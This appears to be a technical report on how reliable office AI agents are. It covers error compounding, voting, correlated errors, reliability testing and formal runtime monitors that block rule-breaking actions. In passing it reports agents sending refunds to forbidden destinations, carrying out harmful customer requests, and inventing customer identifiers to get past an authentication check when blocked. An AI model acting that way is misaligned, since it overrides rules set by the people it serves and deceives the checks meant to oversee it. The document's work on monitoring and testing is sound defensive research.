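Two studies from 2026 suggest that an agent's mistakes make further mistakes more likely, although a falling hazard seems to imply that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a task.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran 10 open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a human up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The researchers also calculated how much success would fall if the risk of failure per unit of task length were constant and medium tasks were twice as long as short ones. Mistral Nemo, which solved 53.5% of short tasks, would then have solved 29% of medium ones, but it solved only 12%. Khanal and colleagues conclude that a confused agent tends to stay confused.

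Their results only partly support that conclusion, because eight of the 10 models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. The study also uses averages over tasks of different lengths to infer the spread of errors, without measuring it step by step. The longer tasks may simply have been harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air, for example, ended 25% of its very long runs before completing the first subtask, compared with 1% of its short runs.

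How long a task takes a person was also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

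Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured accuracy at each step of synthetic tasks that a program could grade exactly. Across long runs by nine models, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. This drop does not strictly show a rising hazard, which is the chance of failure among runs that have not yet failed, because the average appears to include steps after the first error. In one task, the agent makes a series of edits to a string of text, so a single bad edit makes every later result wrong.

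Another of Mittal's tasks is better evidence. The agent uses a tool to follow a chain of links, and it can't see the next link in advance. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of four links, 87% of chains of eight and 13% of chains of 16. If the hazard per link were constant, 87% at eight links would imply 76% at 16. The models are old and the percentages suggest only about 15 runs at each length, but the chains are all the same kind of task, unlike the tasks in METR's collection.

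Because METR's data mixes easy and hard tasks, the average hazard can fall even while the hazard within each run rises. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The average hazard at the first step is 10.5%. After 10 steps, 90% of the easy runs are still going but only 11% of the hard ones. If the hazard then doubles in every run, to 2% and 40%, the average among the surviving runs is 6%, lower than at the start, because most of those runs are on easy tasks.

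Ord had raised the possibility of such an effect in a footnote to the first paper. METR scores each run only as a pass or a failure, so its data cannot show when an agent went wrong. So a k below 1 is no reason to relax supervision of an agent that has worked for three hours without visible trouble.

### Splitting tasks and trying again

Splitting a task into stretches helps because a person or program can check the work between them. Without those checks, splitting does not reduce the chance of failure, since ten stretches of ten steps still contain 100 chances to fail. A checkpoint is a saved state that has passed a check, and the agent can return to it instead of starting again.

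An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a ten-step stretch without error 90.4% of the time. If it can attempt each stretch up to three times, it fails all three attempts in 0.09% of cases, and its chance of finishing the 100-step task correctly rises from 37% to 99%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a check catches every error. If the check misses one faulty stretch in ten, the chance of a correct result drops to 89%. Almost all the remaining failures come from errors the check missed, which more retries can't fix.

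Splitting a task also determines how much of the earlier work the agent can still see, and shortening that record can easily remove something a later step needs. Mittal found that success declined more steeply when the scaffold shortened the history and passed on a condensed state. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notebook for key observations, but it didn't improve long-task scores for any of the 10 models.

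Retrying the whole task works only when failures are partly a matter of luck. An agent that always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third and has even odds on the rest, roughly as GPT-5 did near its horizon, has an average success rate of 50%. Five attempts at each task would solve 66% of them, and unlimited attempts 67%. If the agent instead had even odds on every task, five independent attempts would solve 97%. More retries would probably not help with the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed in the tests by Li and colleagues.

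Retries can also cause harm. If an agent sends a payment and loses the connection before the confirmation arrives, a second attempt may pay the supplier twice. The safe place for a checkpoint is before an irreversible action, and the agent should check the ledger before any retry.

### Voting through a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took splitting to its extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had failed after at most a few hundred moves.

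The researchers gave every move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The table shows the effect on the whole puzzle.

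| Lead required (k) | Whole puzzle correct, p = 99% | Whole puzzle correct, p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost never | almost never |
| 2 | almost never | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method stays practical on very long tasks. With k = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

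The conditions for this result were unusually favourable. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step was small enough for the right answer to be the most likely one, and the position of the disks contained everything the next call needed. Any two correct answers were identical, so a program could count the votes. Two correct reports on a disputed invoice would differ in wording, so counting votes would first require judging whether the reports agree.

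Voting lowers accuracy when the most likely answer is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers its success rate to 23%. Voting on several decisions at once also takes more computation. The chance that two samples match on every decision shrinks with each one added, so the computation needed rises exponentially.

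Errors also had to be largely independent from one sample to the next. In two separate runs on 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, it made far more errors on some moves than on others, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that very long or badly formatted answers often came from flawed reasoning. They discarded these answers instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

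An agent that acts on the world can use the same method if the copies vote on a proposed action and the scaffold executes the winning action once.

### Errors that voters share

Three voters who are each right 90% of the time, and who err independently, produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time. If half of each voter's errors are instead common to all three, they all fail together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each has a 5.3% chance of erring independently, and the majority is right 99.2% of the time. Overall, the majority is right in 0.95 × 0.992, or about 94.2%, of cases. Adding more voters who share the same common errors could never raise this above 95%.

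Decades before language models, engineers hoped to make critical software dependable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much this relies on the versions failing independently. If three versions fail independently, each with a small probability p, the vote fails with a probability of about 3p². Versions that each fail once in a million runs would then together fail about three times in a trillion, but this calculation doesn't hold if they fail on the same inputs.

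In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. As Butler and Finelli recount, they ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict, and the results led them to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Separate power supplies and casings can keep hardware faults independent, but separating programming teams does not guarantee the same for programming errors, because those come from human reasoning and separate teams may reason alike.

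Language models have at least as much in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of benchmarks, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

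In the example of three voters with half their errors in common, the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.47, which is close to what researchers measure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of standard benchmarks, and 0.38 on a harder one. Pairs of models from different developers had only slightly less correlated errors than the average pair.

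Even that average understates how often a whole group fails. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. No vote among these models, and no program that picks one model for each question, could have scored above 94.8%. Seventeen is a small count, so the true rate could be between 3% and 8%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth when its members' errors are correlated. For n voters with an average error correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)φ). Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, which gives 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would have fewer than 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0%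 of items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 annotators as correct and people also disagree about many of the items.

Choosing models from different developers can make their errors less correlated, but this does not guarantee fewer shared errors. For two voters with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to 15 open models that judged true and false claims. They read the verdicts with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different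 families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For two voters that each err 10% of the time, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving each voter's error rate at the original correlation would reduce them to 2.0%.

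Agreement between models can also look convincing when the answer is wrong. In a small comparison of four models on 46 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six questions that all four answered wrongly. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it across samples, so repeated sampling would not have exposed the error. Flawed questions may explain some of these cases.

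For the agent that pays invoices, a vote can remove an occasional misreading of an amount, but it can't correct a goods receipt that records the wrong quantity, because every voter reads the same document. A new count from the warehouse could correct that error.

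## How much reliability testing can demonstrate

Retries, checkpoints and votes can make an agent fail less often, but a company that wants the agent to pay invoices unattended still has to show how rarely the whole system fails. The obvious way is to run the system many times and count the failures. The number of runs needed is easy to calculate, and it grows quickly as the tolerated failure rate shrinks.

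### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each run independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so an agent with a failure rate of 3/n or higher would complete n runs without a failure at most 5% of the time. Testers who see no failures in n runs can therefore put the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

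If the test plan allows one failure, the condition becomes e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 5%, and np rises to about 4.7. Showing that an agent makes fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with at most one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Runs needed with one failure | Time to collect the clean runs at 1,000 invoices a month |
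|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 25 years |

Testers have to choose the test plan in advance. If they aim for 3,000 clean runs, see a failure and extend the test to 4,700, they have given the agent two chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids this problem by using wider intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. Testers who repair the agent after a failure have to restart the count at zero, because the old runs came from a different agent.

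A good agent can easily fail a test that requires 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has only a 74% chance of passing. For a 95% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 runs, so an agent that is likely to pass must have a failure rate far below the one the test is meant to show.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about future runs than it seems. If a tester starts out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely and then sees 3,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is only about one half.

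### Why testing cannot reach aviation's standard

Butler and Finelli set out the limits of this method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. One failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a convincing test would take even longer.

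Extrapolating from earlier repairs doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Having several versions of a program vote on the output doesn't help either, because testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none.

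Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and take little time per test. The expected testing time to the first failure is the time per test divided by the chance of failure per input. A system that handles few inputs can fail more often per input and still meet the same hourly target. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with 10 inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing, one with an input every hour needs 32 years, and one with an input every month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that systems that act rarely usually take longer to process each input, and that grading an answer can take longer than producing it.

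### How far office agents fit the exception

An agent that pays 1,000 invoices a month handles about 1.4 an hour, and nobody expects it to meet aviation's standard. Its testers can also run many copies at once. If a run takes three minutes, 100 copies can finish 3,000 runs in an hour and a half and 300,000 in just over six days.

Grading is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a run costs 50 cents in model fees and a clerk paid $30 an hour spends five minutes checking it. Then 3,000 runs cost $9,000, and 300,000 runs cost $900,000 and take about 14 working years to check. A program that compares the ledger with a known answer would remove most of that cost, but someone would still have to produce thousands of realistic invoices with correct answers.

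Running 80 tasks 40 times each gives 3,200 runs, but these mainly measure how often chance makes the agent fail on those 80 tasks. They provide much less information about the share of other invoices that the agent would always get wrong. For that share, the sample size is 80, and a perfect score rules out only rates above about 1 in 27.

Repeating tests is still useful for finding which tasks can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave a small language model 5,694 safety-test prompts, first five times each and then 150 times each. The average rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. A company should therefore spend its testing budget on more invoices if it wants an average failure rate, and on more runs of each invoice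 if it wants to know which ones to keep from the agent.

### What breaks the calculation

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the conditions for using such statistics. The runs must be independent, the chance of failure must stay constant, the mix of inputs must be the same in testing and in use, and testers must detect every failure. Each of these conditions can fail to hold for agents.

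In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose separate checks on the agent's plan, the state of the world and the physical execution, each with a measured success rate. They argue that standard confidence bounds don't apply to these rates because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones. Testers therefore can't count 30 runs of 100 steps as 3,000 independent trials, but they can count each run as one trial if it starts from the same clean state and receives one grade. Ladkin and Littlewood treat software that resets between jobs in this way, counting everything it receives between two resets as one input. Bensalem and colleagues also object that the same instruction can produce different plans, but this variation alone doesn't invalidate the bounds, because the results of independent trials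 can vary, as coin tosses do.

Memory that carries over from one job to the next reduces the number of independent trials in a test. Suppose an agent works through invoices in batches of 50, and one misunderstanding can spoil a whole batch. 3,000 clean invoices then count as only 60 trials, which is enough to rule out a rate of bad batches above 1 in 20.

The mix of inputs in the new use must be identical to the mix in the operating record, not just similar. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The operating record doesn't contain that combination, so a new user whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures that nobody could have predicted from the record. They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors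 switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

Suppose 1% of the real invoices the payment agent handles are credit notes, the agent gets half of those wrong, and the tests include none. The agent will then fail on at least 1 in 200 real invoices on average, even if it passes every test. Fraudsters make the problem worse because they look for the inputs most likely to fool the agent, and a random sample of past invoices doesn't represent those.

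Grading errors weaken even a large test. When Broadwater and Broadwater checked their automated grader against a person's grades on 200 responses, the two agreed on 80%, and the grader caught 76% of the failures that the person found. If a payment grader missed failures at random at that rate, 3,000 runs with no reported failure would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 760. If the grader wrongly flagged one good run in 1,000, even a perfect agent would have only a 5% chance of a clean record over 3,000 runs, so a person would have to check each reported failure. A grader can also miss one type of failure every time, as three-way matching does with duplicate payments, and extra runs won't reveal the mistake.

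A model update changes the chance of failure. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that testers can keep the structure of an agent's checks after an update but must estimate every probability again from new runs. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a month and gets a new model every three months would collect enough live evidence on each version just as that version was replaced. It can't assume the new version is at least as good, since the Princeton tests found that some new models were no more reliable than their predecessors.

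Comparing a new version of an agent with the old one can take even more work than testing the new one from scratch. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000, testers need about 23,500 runs of each version. Much larger differences can also be hard to confirm. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for an agent to recover from a failed step. With the conservative bound used in the paper, 512 runs of each option were almost never enough to certify a gap of six percentage points.

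### Proving part of the input space

Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of test runs needed by combining proof with sampling. They use a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, to prove that software behaves correctly on some of its inputs, and testers sample only the rest. If the unproved inputs make up a share w of real inputs, it takes about 3w/τ runs on them without a failure to show that the overall failure rate is below τ. For a τ of 10⁻⁹, sampling alone would take about 3 billion runs. Adding proof reduces that to 3 million if one in a thousand real inputs is unproved, and to 3,000 if one in a million is.

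The gain depends on the program. Ray and Thakkar's tool found the exact rate for 59 of 126 programs from a software verification competition, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proof alone. It did better than plain sampling on 64 programs and worse on 62. The tool works only if the inputs are independent whole numbers with a known distribution and the program always gives the same output for the same input.

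Nobody can yet apply this method to a large language model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that exact verification becomes impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. But the method suits the ordinary software around the model. Suppose that code with a proof of correctness pays every routine invoice and passes only the difficult 2% to the agent. Showing an overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take 600 clean runs on difficult invoices instead of 30,000 on invoices of all kinds. The company must have a reliable estimate of the 2% figure, and the agent must succeed on the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

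Levy and Perl favour a statistical shortcut, in which an authority sets the tolerated failure rate and a test certifies that a system meets it. The test makes small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in the strongest wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal curve to these scores and estimates the failure rate from the curve's tail. This can estimate the rate before any failure occurs, but only if the curve also fits scores beyond those observed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution. A payment agent's actions also have no obvious score to fit.

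### Testing from checkpoints

Some harmful outcomes require several things to go wrong in order. A fraudster might have to get a fake supplier onto the approved list, have an invoice matched to an order, get it approved and receive the payment. Testers can start the agent at each stage, as though the earlier safeguards had already failed, and count how often it lets the fraud advance.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what testers can conclude if an agent never passes a stage in testing. If each of four stages is tested ten times, testers can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of passing straight through all four is below about 6 in 100,000. Forty tests of the whole sequence with no passes would only show that this chance is below 9%.

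A fraudster who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed, especially if they can keep partial progress. Each try at one stage counts as an attempt. If every failure sends the fraudster back to the beginning, the same 40 tests show that the chance of eventual success stays below 1% for 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If completed stages stay completed, as when the false supplier remains on the list, the tests show this for only 10 attempts.

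These figures assume that the fraudster cannot skip a stage and that, whatever happened earlier, the chance of passing a stage is no higher in real use than in the prepared tests. The tests do not check either assumption. A shared cause of failure is enough to make the second false. Suppose a hidden condition makes the agent accept everything in 5% of fraud campaigns, and otherwise it accepts nothing. Separate tests of two stages would suggest a 0.25% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 5%.

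### Searching for rare failures

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that failures nobody saw during development are likely to appear once a model is used at a very large scale. Rare-event sampling estimates the probability of such failures by making them more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for that change.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, do this by altering the model's weights. If a failing output is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. In their most easily verified tests, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimates were still rough, and with 128 samples from the smaller of two models,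 about 19 in 20 fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability. The larger had only 2.6 billion parameters. Estimates can also be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces one of the original model's more likely forms of the failure.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They pause many partly written answers at intervals, copy those that seem likely to end in failure, and drop some of the others. They divide each copied answer's probability among its copies, so the estimate is correct on average, and misjudging which answers are likely to fail only makes it less precise. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from particle simulation.

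Yang and Liu's methods, as tested, both need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. They also need an automatic grader with very few false alarms. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10 million and the grader wrongly flags 1 output in 10,000, almost every flag is a false alarm. The most important limitation for the payment agent is that these methods estimate the chance of failure on one fixed input. They could show how often the agent would mishandle a particular invoice over repeated runs, but not how many of next month's invoices it will mishandle.

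### Which failure rates testing can support

A few hundred representative runs can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 different tasks, correctly graded, for each version of the agent. Published benchmarks are too small for this. Even a perfect score on all 507 tasks in the study by Li and colleagues would rule out only rates above about 1 in 170, and only for work that resembles those tasks. Evidence from supervised use costs less to collect. If a clerk already reviews every payment, three months of work provides 3,000 graded real invoices, though their value depends on how many errors the clerk catches.

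Testing can demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for high-volume work that a program can grade, or where code that has been proved correct handles most cases. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a range whose strict end is 1 in 100,000. Most office agents can't demonstrate that rate on live work because the model will change long before they complete 300,000 runs. Simulated invoices could provide enough runs, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulation matched real invoices.

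The worst errors must be rarer still. An agent service that makes a million payments a month and empties a customer's account once in 100,000 payments would empty ten accounts a month. For failures this serious, aviation's software standard, DO-178, requires more than testing. Developers must also trace each requirement through the whole development process, as Levy and Perl describe. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a language model, but developers can put ordinary software between the model and the bank, with rules that block such a payment whatever the model proposes.

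## Checking actions against formal rules before they run

A runtime monitor is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks any action that would break a rule. The rules stay the same even when a document the agent reads, such as an invoice, misleads it.

### How a monitor handles one action

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a monitor that keeps a trace of all tool calls so far, with their inputs and outputs. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C reads the tool's name and arguments. If a rule depends on other facts, such as who placed an order, Agent-C looks them up through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. It then adds the proposed call to the trace and runs a solver to check whether the rules can still hold.

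In Agent-C, the scaffold runs a call and records the result only if the solver gives a positive answer within two minutes. If the answer is negative or the solver times out, the scaffold blocks the call and the model has to propose another. After a fixed number of rejected proposals, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead.

Putting the same rules in the model's instructions is less dependable. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund through PayPal, and the model tried to send it there. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

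### One rule, two traces

Temporal logic can express rules about order, such as "verify a supplier before paying it", which a list of permitted tools can't. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, adds two basic operators to ordinary logic, as *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents* (2023) explains. "Next" means a statement holds at the following step, and "until" means one statement holds until another becomes true. Logicians define "eventually" and "always" from these.

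Suppose the payment agent may not pay a supplier unless that supplier passed verification earlier in the run. The rule has to refer to the supplier named in each call, so it needs variables as well as an order of events:

For every step t and supplier s, if step t is pay(s), then some earlier step t′ < t is verify(s) with the result "approved".

| Step | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|
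| 1 | verify(Supplier A): approved | verify(Supplier A): approved |
| 2 | read(invoice 17): Supplier A, $900 | read(invoice 18): Supplier B, $900 |
| 3 | pay(Supplier A, $900) | pay(Supplier B, $900) |

The first two steps of each trace are not payments, so they can't break the rule. At step 3 of the compliant trace, s is Supplier A, and step 1 is the verification the rule requires. At step 3 of the violating trace, s is Supplier B, which no earlier step verified, so the monitor blocks the payment. If the agent then verifies Supplier B and proposes the payment again, the rule holds and the payment goes through. A rule that only required verifying some supplier before any payment would have allowed both traces.

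A monitor can't decide every rule in time to block a violation. If the agent must record each payment in the ledger afterwards, the monitor can't call a missing entry a violation while the agent could still write it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) leaves rules of this kind until the run is over. Agent-C checks them when the agent tries to finish, and ends the run with an error if a required call is missing. In both cases, the payment has already been made. A designer who wants to block violations before they happen has to rewrite the rule so that it refers only to the past, for example by forbidding a new payment while an earlier one is missing from the ledger.

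### How much work the model keeps

The simplest monitor would be a language model that judges whether each action obeys the policy, but it could make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent. Nguyen found in *VerAct* that checking with language models lowered performance by 41%, and attributed this to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). In VerAct, the model therefore only proposes actions, and a separate symbolic program decides whether they are safe.

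Across 28,080 episodes with four models, VerAct's agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Agents with guardrails made of generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time. A correct checker can't let a violation of its own rules through, so the absence of violations mainly confirms that the program works as designed, though by the rule of three it would also put the violation rate below about 1 in 9,400. The success rate is more informative, because a safe checker could easily have left the agents unable to finish anything.

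Agent-C's perfect score calls for the same caution, because any working monitor would ensure that the agent obeys the rules. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 34 tasks in which the customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. Without the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 77.4% of these tasks and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Both obeyed them in every task with it. The researchers also listed by hand the harmful actions that each dishonest customer wanted, which gives a more independent measure. Sonnet carried out the harmful request in 29% of the retail attacks without the monitor and in none with it.

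*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) proves properties of the monitor's code before the agent starts work. A language model turns a plain-language security request into a Python function that allows or denies actions. It also writes a contract for the function, with preconditions on its inputs and postconditions on its result. The system resolves ambiguities with the user and runs tests. A program verifier then tries to prove that whenever the preconditions hold, the function finishes and the postconditions hold. If the proof fails, the model uses the verifier's error report to revise the code.

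The proof does not cover the function's inputs. At run time, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. A function that correctly refuses unverified suppliers will still allow a bad payment if the model gives it the wrong supplier's name. Agent-C avoids this by taking the arguments directly from the tool call.

The tests of VeriGuard don't show how much the proof adds. On a benchmark of attacks against agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks with it, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof.

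### Acting before a violation is close

Blocking an agent's next action can be too late to prevent a violation. For example, a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended for ten minutes needs a warning while it still has time to return. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that an agent will break a rule later in the run.

Developers first choose the yes-or-no facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs, and uses the frequencies to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. It then calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. For household tasks, it adds one to the count of every possible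 move between states, so that moves missing from the recorded runs don't get a probability of zero.

Suppose the payment agent had drafted a payment to an unverified supplier in ten recorded cases, then verified the supplier in seven and tried to pay without verification in three. If these are the only possible moves and verified payments are safe, the estimated chance of a violation is (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33%. A monitor that requires at least a 70% chance of staying safe would therefore intervene before the agent proposed the payment.

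In driving simulations where a mixture of neural networks and hand-written control logic drove the car instead of a language model, ProbGuard's earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a violation. But at the alarm threshold that produced this warning, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold with no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation.

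ProbGuard's probability estimates are also rough. To be 95% confident that an estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth, ProbGuard would need between 185 and 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task and the kind of guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task.

Another way to look ahead is to check the whole plan. *Soteria* (2026) uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to work out what the agent will know at each point in a plan. Dafny can then find tool calls that would violate the policy and places where the plan would get stuck. This works only if there is a plan to check, and Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, that most agents in realistic use choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

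### What blocking costs in completed tasks

How a monitor responds to a violation greatly affects how much work the agent completes. The table shows results for VeriGuard on agents under attack and for ProbGuard on household tasks. The two tests measure different harms, so the figures can be compared only within each system.

| System | Response | Successful attacks or unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
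|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard | End the task | 0% | 0% |
| VeriGuard | Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| VeriGuard | Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| VeriGuard | Ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| VeriGuard | Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |
| ProbGuard | No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| ProbGuard | Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
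| ProbGuard | Stop if it is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| ProbGuard | Warn the agent if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

An agent needs to know why the monitor blocked its action. VeriGuard did best when it blocked the action, explained why, and asked the agent for a new plan. Blocking without an explanation left many tasks unfinished, and asking for a new plan without blocking anything let some attacks succeed.

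A monitor that only blocks unsafe actions can leave agents unable to complete most of their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. The monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. When blocked, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check, and many got stuck repeating failed attempts. Researchers call this drop in task completion the verifier tax. The review rates the evidence as very uncertain because nobody has repeated the study.

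Agent-C had the opposite effect on the same benchmark. The conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Stronger models explain only part of this, because Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either model in the verifier-tax study, improved from 11.3% to 42.1% on the retail tasks. The larger reason is probably that Agent-C gets a permitted replacement for each blocked call. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 44% longer under Agent-C than without a monitor.

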